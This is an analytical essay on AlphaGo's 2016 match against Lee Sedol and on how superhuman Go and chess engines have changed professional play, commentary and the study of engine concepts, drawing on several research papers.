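AlphaGo won the third game and with it the match. Go Magic estimates that AlphaGo was leading the fourth game by about ten points when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones near the centre, in an area Black seemed to have sealed off.

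AlphaGo answered badly. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) cites Hassabis's tweets during the game, which placed the mistake at move 79. AlphaGo's value network still estimated about a 70 percent chance of winning at that point, and the estimate did not plunge until move 87. For eight moves, AlphaGo relied on an estimate that was far too high. Its play then deteriorated, and Lee won after 180 moves.

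The professional Michael Redmond, who commentated in English, told the American Go E-Journal (2016) that move 78 was brilliant and had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li reportedly called it divine. But a strong British amateur wrote that day in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that two professionals on the American broadcast, Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, could not make the move work if Black answered correctly. Other players in the thread identified the correct answer as L10, the point next to Lee Sedol's stone. AlphaGo had played K10 instead.

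In 2018 a hobbyist tried the position on Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, and described the results in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero for analysis*. Before the wedge, the engine gave Black more than an 80 percent chance of winning. It searched the position 5 million times without examining Lee's move. When the hobbyist played the wedge, Leela Zero gave the same reply as AlphaGo and kept to AlphaGo's moves until move 83, where it chose a different one. From there it played both sides, and the wedge was not enough for White to win.

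If that result is right, AlphaGo could still have saved the game after its reply at move 79. But the result comes from one continuation, played by a small early network that shared AlphaGo's blind spot, so the network may easily have missed something for White. KataGo's analysis is stronger evidence. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the wedge. Go Magic also says that the move should not work by the standard of modern engines, and that Black was still well ahead after it.

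Lee's wedge, the most celebrated human move of the match, was probably unsound, meaning that a correct reply would have beaten it. It was still an excellent choice because Lee was losing. If every quiet move loses against normal play, a move that loses only to the correct reply is better, however likely the opponent is to find that reply. According to one reply to the Leela Zero test, some commentators had thought the wedge might work if White first played a forcing move at G11.

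Hassabis put the chance of a human playing the wedge at under 1 in 10,000, which probably explains why it succeeded. The policy network rated the move so unlikely that the search barely explored it, so AlphaGo had no good reply ready. Lee couldn't have known this when he found a weakness on the board that happened to coincide with one in the program.

People also read too much into Lee's win. Song Taegon, commentating in Korean, thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better and predicted a far closer fifth game.

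### A blunder that wasn't

Fan Hui wrote the official commentary on that last game. According to his account in *Challenge Match*, AlphaGo was in a complicated fight on the left side and had a strong continuation that many of the live commentators had seen. At move 58 it made a different exchange, and its group of stones died. To people watching, AlphaGo seemed to have collapsed, as it had two days before.

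Fan later checked the data and found that the program's win rate, its estimate of its own chance of winning, had barely changed. He agreed that the exchange was foolish if the aim was to find the best move. But White was not behind on the board as a whole, and with the dead stones in place, an attack at the bottom that had previously failed now worked. The win rate rose from 56 percent at move 26 to above 70 percent by move 68.

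Lee was delighted with his gains. At move 79 he could have run out into the centre with a threatened group, and Fan thought he would have done so nine times out of ten. He played safe instead, and Fan suspects the main reason was that he felt he was ahead. AlphaGo won the game, and Fan says move 79 was perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the whole match.

Fan was close to DeepMind and was guessing at what Lee was thinking. The steady win rate is not independent evidence either, because a similar figure of 70 percent had been badly misleading in game 4. This time, however, the rest of the game supported the figure. AlphaGo had played an inferior move, as the commentators said, but they were wrong to think that it had lost its advantage. A program that maximises its chance of winning is not trying to win by a larger margin, so it can give points away without much harm.

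### Insight added and insight missed

Kasparov's team mistook a program fault for deep calculation, while the first commentators on move 37 mistook a strong move for an operator's slip. These opposite errors began in the same way. When a move matches no familiar pattern, an expert has little to judge it by except an opinion of whoever played it. Kasparov respected Deep Blue's power to calculate, so he attributed the rook move to calculation. He had a low opinion of its judgement, so he attributed the quiet moves in game 2 to a human. In Seoul, the commentators' opinion of AlphaGo rose after its first wins and dropped when it lost game 4, and their interpretations of its odd moves changed accordingly.

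Experts are also very good at finding reasons. Kasparov's advisers worked out a purpose for a move that had none, through competent analysis of real variations. Lanctot's colleagues in London did much the same for a move that happened to be good. So an expert who can think of a plan behind a move has learned little about whether it is sound. She learns more by comparing the move with its alternatives. The rook move was clearly worse, because the alternative would have lasted longer. Move 37 compares well with its alternatives when KataGo analyzes the position, but in March 2016 no one outside DeepMind had a comparable program.

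### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. Yudkowsky argued that if you could predict exactly where a stronger chess player would move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. Since you are weaker, you can't predict all the moves, but you can confidently predict that the stronger player will beat you.

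A thought experiment by Yudkowsky shows that this is not a contradiction. You estimate the probability of each move Kasparov might make in every position, then build a player that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast for any single move is the same for both players. But if they met, you would bet heavily on the real Kasparov, because his choices depend on features of the position that you can't see, while the imitation only draws at random from your estimates. Beyond your guesses about a stronger player's individual moves, you also know that the moves tend to lead to a win.

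Elo ratings already work in this way, since they predict results without any information about how either player plays.

The first step of the argument holds only if prediction is perfect. Strong players guess many of a champion's moves correctly and still lose because of the few they get wrong. Players can also fail to predict a move but understand it once it is played. Fan writes that AlphaGo's move 40 in game 5 had surpassed everyone's imagination, "but having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one."

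A more serious limit is that you must already know who is stronger, and few people knew that before the match in Seoul. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program had mastered draughts, expected Lee to win, and that Hajin Lee gave the two sides equal chances. They had seen AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, the same games that made Lee confident, but these were five months old and the program had kept training since. Forecasting was easy once AlphaGo had won three games in a row.

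It was also wrong about the next game. A forecast of this kind is about averages. If AlphaGo had an 80 percent chance of winning each game, Lee would win at least one game in five with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

One loss in five games is what we should expect from a much stronger player, so AlphaGo's loss in game 4 isn't evidence against the argument or evidence that Lee had figured out how AlphaGo played.

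### How much to trust one strange move

A single move is a much smaller sample than a game. Yudkowsky argues that a stronger player's moves will surprise you and will mostly turn out well. But a surprising move isn't necessarily good, since a faulty program's moves are surprising too. How likely it is to be good depends on how often each type of surprise occurs.

Suppose that, in positions where an engine is level or ahead, 20 of every 1,000 moves surprise the experts because they are better than the experts realise, and 2 because they are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they will do for the purpose. The chance that a surprising move is good is then

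20 / (20 + 2) = 91 percent.

An expert who rejected all 22 surprising moves would be wrong about 20 of them and right about 2. Suppose that when the same engine is clearly losing, 5 moves in 1,000 are good surprises and 15 are mistakes. The chance that a surprising move is good then falls to 5 / 20, or 25 percent.

There is reason to expect a drop of this kind. When nearly every move loses, the engine's scores for them are nearly equal, so an evaluation error can easily change which one it plays. After move 87 of game 4, AlphaGo made a string of moves that the commentators rightly found silly. Deep Blue's rook move also came in a position that experts could see was lost. If Campbell is right, the move was caused by a fault unrelated to the evaluation, but Kasparov should still have been suspicious of it because the position was lost. By contrast, move 37 came early in a balanced game, from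 a program that had beaten Lee the day before.

A player who can't explain an engine's move can still ask how strong the engine has proved to be and who was winning when it played the move. On these grounds, the commentators should have taken move 37 seriously from the start, and Kasparov should have given the rook move little thought. But the same reasoning would have misled an observer about AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge, which was a mistake even though AlphaGo was a strong program and seemed to be comfortably ahead.

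## Professional Go after ten years with superhuman engines

Players outside DeepMind could not check AlphaGo's moves with a comparable program until February 2017, when an update brought AlphaGo's methods to Leela, a Go program that anyone could use. Leela Zero and KataGo followed, and today a professional can put any position into an engine and see its top-rated move and win rate within seconds. Players cannot use an engine during a tournament game, so their games show whether access to a stronger engine the rest of the time improves experts' own judgement.

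### Moves closer to the engine's

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, an engine estimated the player's win rate after that move and after the engine's own choice. The difference measured the move's quality. If the estimates were 49 and 52 percent, the move was 3 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. The researchers counted a move as novel if they had not observed it in earlier games.

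After engines overtook people in 2016, professionals' moves became significantly better by this measure. Novel moves also became more common, and players who made them now tended to play better. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines prompted players to break away from traditional moves and explore new ones, which may have improved their decisions.

Players train with engines and this measure also uses an engine to score their moves, so a player can score well by copying engine moves without understanding them. Game results can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because Elo ratings only compare players with one another. If all professionals improved equally, their ratings would stay the same.

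Some players doubt that the gain is large. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with engines, argues that Shin and colleagues' own data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. A simpler explanation for any gain may be that professionals have memorised the engine's opening moves and play the rest of the game much as they did before. If so, the improvement should be concentrated in the opening.

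### How much of it is memory?

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's 2017 update, a professional's move gave a win probability that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent.

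That sounds tiny, but each player makes 15 of those 30 moves. If the costs simply add up, a player who had improved by the average amount, against one who had not improved at all, would gain

15 × 0.756 = 11 percentage points,

and so have about a 61 percent chance of winning after 30 moves instead of 50. The engine's win rate assumes very strong play from there on, however. People make more mistakes later, so a lead of this size is worth less to them.

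There is fairly good evidence that engines caused the improvement. Move quality had been rising by only 0.007 points a quarter before the update, and after it the rise was faster by a further 0.116 points a quarter. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones, as one would expect if younger players took to engines more readily. Chinese and South Korean players also improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Choi and colleagues argue that Japan took less interest in engines, partly because people there searched Google for AlphaGo much less often. (Google searches are an odd measure of interest in China, where the government blocks Google.)

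We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from judgement. The improvement was greatest early in the game. Choi and colleagues say this is because uncertainty is higher then and players have more to learn, but memorised openings would produce the same pattern. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the first 40, 50 and 60 moves, but all of these include the first 30, so a gain confined to the opening would still show up.

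*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same four researchers, examined openings more directly. For centuries, players have refined and memorised joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. The paper tracked how often each sequence of the first eight alternating moves occurred in the first corner where a fight began, using 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

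The old favourite joseki disappeared quickly after Leela's update. The most popular sequence of the new period had almost never occurred before and soon accounted for 18.7 percent of the total. A joseki is supposed to leave both players with equal chances, and by the engine's estimates the new sequences do this better than the old ones.

Players also came to rely on far fewer sequences. The four most common had made up 8 to 13 percent of the total for about 15 years, and their share rose to as much as 37 percent. The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the shares. If players used n sequences equally often, each would have a share of 1/n and the index would be

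n × (1/n)² = 1/n.

The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to professionals going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

Professionals now spend less time on these opening moves and more time later in the game, where they can't prepare with an engine. This is strong evidence that they have memorised the openings, so the memory objection is at least partly right. But professionals memorised joseki long before there were engines, and nobody thought this made them worse judges. Simon would have counted such recall as part of their intuition. The important question is whether the new knowledge still helps once the game leaves the positions a player has studied. Players may also do better there because they have more time, even if their judgement has not changed.

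The shift was greater among the best players. The ten most common sequences of 2021 made up 66.8 percent of the sequences used by players in the top tenth of the rankings, and 52.6 percent of those used by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top professionals are better than weaker ones at working out why an engine's move is good and how to follow it up. This may be true, but how often someone plays a sequence is poor evidence of how well they understand it. The best players may simply prepare more thoroughly because their opponents do too.

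### More complicated positions

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied play after the opening by measuring how much the parts of the board depend on one another, which they call "tension". A player can deal with each local fight separately in a simple position, but in a complicated one a single stone can affect several groups and territories at once.

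They start by having KataGo estimate who will end up owning each point on the board. They divide the position into groups of connected stones and contested areas of empty points, then add a stone at a random empty point and see how the estimates change. Repeating this with different points shows which parts of the board change together. The strength of the link between two parts, i and j, is

w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δi × Δj| × a factor for size and safety.

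Here d is the distance between the parts, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills, and Δi and Δj are the changes in expected ownership. The last factor includes how many empty points a group still touches, since a group that touches none is captured.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. It is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked to one another. For example, in a position with six parts where every link has a strength of 1, the tension is 1 if the parts form three separate pairs and 5 if each part is linked to all the others.

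Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. Tension stayed fairly level until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Professional play therefore became more complicated after AlphaGo, but the change had begun about eight years earlier.

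Cerioli and colleagues point out that the early rise coincided with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. Professionals probably learned little from these programs, which were much weaker than they were. The collection also combines international tournaments with Japanese title matches, and several of the international events did not exist in 1980, so a change in who was playing could explain part of the trend. The researchers fit their straight line to only twelve periods, so the evidence that engines had an effect is mostly the peak right after AlphaGo.

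Higher tension also doesn't indicate better play. Among human players, beginners produce the most, because they crowd their stones together in local fights, and tension falls as players get stronger. Random moves produce a lot too. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that professionals have not simply improved in the way players usually do, since that should have lowered the tension. They think professionals have learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled and coordinate its different parts. In support, they show that tension in games between equally matched engines is close to, or slightly above, that in modern professional games.

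An official of the Korean Go association offers a less flattering explanation in the 세계일보 newspaper report *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*. The official says players follow the engine's sequence for a while but can't keep up with it completely, so at some point they leave it, and a fight in the centre often starts there. This fits some of Cerioli and colleagues' own measurements. Compared with professionals before 2016, modern ones play closer to the previous move and more often in direct contact with enemy stones, and their games contain more captures. Both explanations could be right, since players may have learned from engines to tolerate complicated positions and also end up in them because their preparation runs out.

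### Mistakes in the middle game

The title of Cerioli and colleagues' paper claims that people have learned to handle complexity. Showing this would require evidence that players make fewer mistakes in complicated positions than they used to. The researchers counted mistakes only in professional games since 2016, so they have no earlier rate for comparison.

The researchers defined a mistake as a move that loses at least three points of territory by KataGo's estimate. They followed each game only until one side's win rate left the range from 10 to 90 percent. In these balanced positions, engines made mistakes on 2.1 percent of moves and professionals on 4.4 percent. Over whole games, the engines' rate was much higher, at 21 percent against 5 percent for professionals, because an engine that is far ahead gives points away safely, and one that is hopelessly behind plays on when a professional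 would resign.

Professionals made almost no mistakes in the first 40 moves. Their mistake rate was between 5 and 10 percent from about move 80 to move 150, and approached 15 percent around moves 170 to 190. Engines' rates stayed low throughout. This pattern would be expected if professionals have learned the opening well and must rely on their own judgment afterwards. But the opening may always have had few mistakes this large, and late in a game players are tired and short of time. Games that are still balanced after 170 moves may also be unusually difficult.

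Human mistakes also reduce the practical value of a better opening. Cerioli and colleagues report that engines turn an early lead of 1.5 to 2 points of territory into a decisive advantage, while professionals' errors repeatedly put the result back in doubt. A player slightly ahead after the opening can still lose that lead in the middle game, where mistakes are larger and more frequent.

Taken together, the studies show that professionals' opening moves have improved by an engine's standard, though much of this is probably knowledge they prepared beforehand. Their middle games have become more complicated, but nobody has shown as clearly that their judgement there is better. Lee Sedol has no doubt that professionals have improved overall. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that Lee compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current top player, to the difference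 between heaven and earth. The remark is generous to his successor, but as a retired champion Lee is well placed to judge.

### Learning without reasons

Professionals used to study by playing each other and reviewing the games together. According to 세계일보, a long-established study group for Korean professionals lost its purpose once everyone could analyse alone with KataGo. The program marks its preferred move with a blue spot on the board. Live in the Future retells Michelle Kim's account of the new routine from her February 2026 report for MIT Technology Review, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. Every morning, Shin Jin-seo follows the blue spots and rearranges the stones to try to understand the suggested moves. He called it "almost like an ascetic practice".

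Go engines give very good advice with almost no reasons. In a passage from Kim's report, quoted in the forum thread *Article* (towforce, 2026), one top professional says the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". According to the report, even the best players don't understand all of its moves. Go professionals therefore rely mostly on the engine's overwhelming record. They can partly check its advice by trying their own move and seeing how the engine answers, but the engine also judges the result.

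Professional Go seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning an intuition. The game is perfectly regular, and an engine gives feedback on every move within seconds. But this feedback is on results, and Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learn less from this than from information about the task itself. A player can see that a move lowered her win rate by four percentage points, but not what to look for next time. She has to work out the pattern herself and may get it wrong.

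In an interview with 경향신문, *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, says an engine gives children the answer so easily that they may lose the ability to think for themselves. He fears that a pupil who relies on engines before developing a basic understanding will only be able to solve problems he already knows. A ten-year-old in the article who had won a junior world title seems to have avoided this. He uses an engine only to look over openings before a tournament and thinks real games matter more for now.

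Ryu's worry is plausible. He is raising the memory objection from a teacher's point of view, but he offers no evidence that pupils who use engines become worse at unfamiliar positions. The studies of professionals can't provide that evidence, because the players in them learned the game before engines were any good. The first generation to grow up with engines is only now turning professional.

### Thirty-seven percent agreement

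Several accounts measure imitation by how often a player's move matches the engine's first choice. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, gives a 2022 figure of 37.5 percent for Shin Jin-seo. Live in the Future puts the professional average at 28.5 percent, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a commentary site, not a published study.

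Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* presents Shin's figure alongside the claim that professionals now copy engines instead of developing their own style. The figure alone can't support that claim. Some moves are obviously necessary, so strong players must have chosen many of the same moves before engines existed. Without knowing how often they did, we can't tell how much of the agreement is imitation.

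It also doesn't mean that Shin is wrong 62.5 percent of the time. In the games that Cerioli and colleagues scored, professionals made a three-point mistake on only about 5 percent of their moves. If they disagree with the engine on some 70 percent of moves, most of those disagreements lose them little. A position often has several good moves, so a player can have a style without playing badly.

Lee Sedol thinks something valuable has been lost. He told MIT Technology Review that he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." The joseki figures partly support his view. By 2021, most corner openings among the highest-ranked players came from the same ten sequences, so a player's taste evidently mattered less there than it had.

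This is consistent with Shin and colleagues' finding that professionals play more novel moves than before, because the two studies measure different things. A move is novel if earlier players did not play it, while diversity is how much players differ from one another at the same time. If everyone switches to the same new opening, play becomes more novel and less diverse. The new opening also leads to middle-game positions that nobody has seen before, so novelty can rise further even if no player is trying to be original.

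The evidence for lost style therefore comes mainly from the first few moves in a corner. Professionals now spend less time on this part of the game and more on the part where their play differs. Lee's complaint is also about what Go is for, and measuring diversity cannot settle that question. Shin Jin-seo, who has gained more from engines than almost anyone, has a similar concern. 경향신문 quotes him as saying that an engine looks only for the winning answer, while players should also think about why they play. He now wants to play Go that he can explain.

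### The engine on the screen

Most people learn of an engine's judgement through a commentator. Korean Go broadcasts now show an engine's estimate beside the board nearly all the time, so viewers can see at once when a player has made a mistake.

*When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) examines how commentators talk about engines' win-rate estimates, using about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary posted on YouTube from 2016 to 2025. The commentary comes from two broadcasters and several professionals with their own channels. In 54 broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a win-rate graph was on screen for an average of 97.99 percent of the time. In the same period, only 2.63 percent of sentences on the main channel, BadukTV, referred to the engine.

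That second figure includes every sentence that names an AI system or cites its win rate, graph or estimate of the point gap. Only about half of these sentences name an AI system. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all sentences that name one.

| BadukTV commentary | Sentences that refer to the engine | Share of these that name AI | All sentences that name AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to 2017 | 0.38% | 76.4% | 0.29% |
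| 2018 to 2020 | 1.35% | 44.5% | 0.60% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 2.63% | 53.7% | 1.41% |

Commentators on BadukTV name AI about five times as often as they did just after AlphaGo's victory. They also now have an engine's estimate in front of them almost continuously, and their talk about its numbers has grown even more. Kwak concludes that the name "AI" is receding from the commentary while talk of win rates persists, but the table supports only the narrower claim that the name has become less common relative to talk of the numbers. The name is less common still on the professionals' own channels, where 28.7 percent of the sentences that refer to the engine use it, compared with 38.6 percent for the two broadcasters together.

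### Who says White is ahead?

A listener needs to know where a judgement comes from in order to question it. If a commentator says AI recommends a certain move, a viewer can ask whether the engine might be wrong, or whether a human could follow the advice. But if the commentator points to the same move and says "This side looks good", the viewer can't tell whether the opinion is the professional's or the engine's, and may think the two agree when only one of them has judged the position.

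Korean grammar lets a commentator end a sentence with a form that means "it says that…" or "they say that…" without naming the source. Kwak gives an example in which a commentator tells viewers, "It says to block on this side now." In other cases, commentators distinguish the engine's judgement from a human's. One remarks that a move takes the win rate to 55 percent, "but a human cannot really play it that way." This helps viewers who want to learn from the game, because an engine's best move may be a bad one for a player who can't find the moves that have to follow.

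Kwak calls the explicit mentions "hooks of contestability", places where an audience can recognise the machine as the source and challenge it. A sample of only 619 live chat messages suggests that viewers respond to them. Around sentences that referred to the engine, 20.4 percent of messages discussed AI, compared with 5.8 percent at other times. Most of these viewers deferred to the engine. Only a few challenged it, including one who wrote that KataGo's reading really was weak. Some viewers also named AI when the commentator had only cited a number, so they seem to have recognised the source without being told.

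Kwak cautions that the 2.63 percent figure does not measure how far commentators depend on the engine, since a commentator may follow its advice without mentioning it. Commentators may also leave out the name because everyone can already see the engine's assessment, just as a football commentator doesn't keep reading out the score. Transcripts can't show whether experts have stopped questioning the engine or simply don't mention it.

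The main limit of Kwak's study is that it covers only Go commentary. Kwak thinks commentators do little harm there by not naming the engine as their source, because the engine is nearly always right, viewers know it is there, and a wrong evaluation hurts nobody. Kwak predicts that the same habit would be more worrying where a machine is less reliable and its errors can injure people, but leaves this for others to test.

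## Whether explanations help players judge an engine's move

Go professionals have to guess why KataGo prefers a move. If engines gave reasons, players might learn faster and get better at telling a deep move from a mistake, but these benefits don't always go together. An explanation can teach a player to find similar moves herself. It can also persuade her to accept a move she would otherwise have rejected, which helps only if the move is good.

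In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched DeepMind's AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have, showed examples to four grandmasters, and tested whether the players could then use the ideas.

### Finding an idea inside a network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside the program and found many, although it had not been trained on human games. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts unfamiliar to humans, so they could not start from a list of known ones.

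The researchers started from positions where the policy networks of two AlphaZero versions, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. AlphaZero learned the ideas that separate these versions late in training, so those ideas are probably not elementary. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated highest and some lines that it had examined but rated lower.

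At every position along a line, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. The researchers worked with two late layers, which have 16,384 numbers each, and assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in such a list. A direction is a set of weights, v, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If z stands for the network's numbers, the program looks for weights such that

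v · z (good line, after move t) ≥ v · z (poor line, after move t)

for every move t, and it keeps the total size of the weights as small as it can. (For an idea that consists in preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.) Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero.

Here is an invented example with three numbers instead of 16,384.

| | Good line | Poor line | Difference |
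|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 4, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 2, −1 |
| After move 2 | 2, 6, 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |

Suppose the good line must score at least 1 more than the poor line each time. Without a minimum gap, weights of zero would satisfy the inequality. Only the middle number is reliably higher in the good line, so the smallest weights that work are 0, 0.5 and 0. With these weights, the good line scores 2.5 and 3, and the poor line scores 1.5 and 2.

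The resulting direction has no label and could represent a new idea, an old one, or a quirk of a single position. To rule out quirks, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions where the same weights separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a poorer one. They call these positions prototypes and drew the grandmasters' puzzles from them.

The researchers then checked whether a machine could learn a concept from its prototypes. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

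The remaining concepts also had to be new. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in the internal numbers it produced for each set. They tried to rebuild each concept from each set of directions, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's set gave a closer match than the grandmasters' no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the novelty test.

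The test for whether a concept is "new" only compares it with a sample of games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may well already know a "new" idea that is seldom played.

### Four grandmasters take the test

The four players had all held world championship titles, in classical, blitz or women's chess. Schut and colleagues chose players this strong because the concepts might be just within their reach. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, with no verbal explanation or label. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

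| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16. Together, the players improved from 25 percent correct to about 47 percent. Nearly half of the additional correct answers came from the player who had started with none.

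Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Even the least scattered scores consistent with these results would have a standard error of about 0.32. The gain could still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. If players had been equally likely to improve or get worse on each of the ten concepts where their scores changed, they would have improved on at least eight about 5 percent of the time.

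A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Someone who has just seen a dozen strange, quiet moves by AlphaZero may start looking for similar ones without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test, and the researchers did use a control of this kind for the pupil network. They assigned puzzles to the grandmasters' two tests at random, but with four puzzles per concept, the final test could easily have had simpler puzzles by chance.

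The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who learned well from it would pick up any blind spots it had.

### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can drive it away at once by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the grandmaster's choice, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

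But Black may regret that pawn move. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, and the players exchange pieces in the centre until White's queen stands on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, opening a line from his bishop to the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of 3 points.

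White stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves his king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. So the odd bishop move matters because it makes a later sacrifice work.

The same concept appeared in a second puzzle, in which White makes a quiet queen move and later, in one line, gives up a pawn in front of his king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and could explain what it prevented, but called the pawn plan "not natural". The grandmaster's score on puzzles with this concept rose from none of four to two of four.

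Players also described AlphaZero's moves as "clever", "something new" and "very complicated". These remarks show that the players admired the moves, but Kasparov's advisers also found a deep purpose in a rook move that a program fault had probably caused. The grandmasters knew that the solutions came from AlphaZero, so they had reason to look for merit in them, but they did not always find it. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a case where a player disagreed with the program.

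### Ideas without names

It is hard to say what the bishop puzzle and the queen puzzle have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the position of White's pieces. That description would fit many good chess plans, and the researchers admit that it may miss much of the concept.

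One possible reason is that chess vocabulary doesn't fit what an engine's network computes. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in its deeper layers.

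Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) conclude in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts. Chess players can discuss games briefly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin". Without a term for what AlphaGo recognised before it played move 37, or for AlphaZero's unnamed concepts, players would need a paragraph to describe the idea every time. An old word can also mislead. Someone who calls a pattern in a network "king safety" will tend to assume that the network treats king safety as people do. With a new word, they are more likely to remember that nobody has checked whether it does.

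A useful word also can't be too broad or too detailed. It is true that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position, but knowing this won't help anyone choose a move. No player could use a complete record of the network's arithmetic, even though it would be accurate.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the objection that people can describe anything new with existing words if they take long enough, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and don't combine easily with other words. They also concede that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, which is the weak point of their proposal for chess. Their experiments taught a language model new words to control things such as the length of its answers, and did not test whether a new word helps a person understand a move. They cite the grandmaster study as a success in teaching alien concepts, which is more than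 its design can support (Kim is an author of both papers). The grandmasters in that study also learned from examples, without being given a word for the concept.

A new chess term would be worth having if two players who had learned it agreed on which unfamiliar positions it described. Otherwise, they might only have a common word for something they still didn't understand.

### Do the sentences contain any chess?

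Most players would probably still prefer a written explanation to a set of puzzles, and language models write fluently about chess. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how good such explanations are. They asked eight language models to use motifs to explain why Stockfish rates one move above another. A motif is a statement that is either true or false of a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material."

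To score a motif, Press and Golubev had Stockfish play on from each of the two moves and collected the resulting positions. They showed the model four positions where the better move had kept its advantage and four that followed the weaker move. They then applied the motif to eight new positions of each kind, and to eight where the side had begun with the better move but later lost the advantage. A good motif is true only while the advantage lasts. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

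The cases where a player threw away an advantage show which explanations merely describe the board. One explanation, "Black has a pawn on d6", correctly separated the examples, but the pawn was still there after the advantage was gone.

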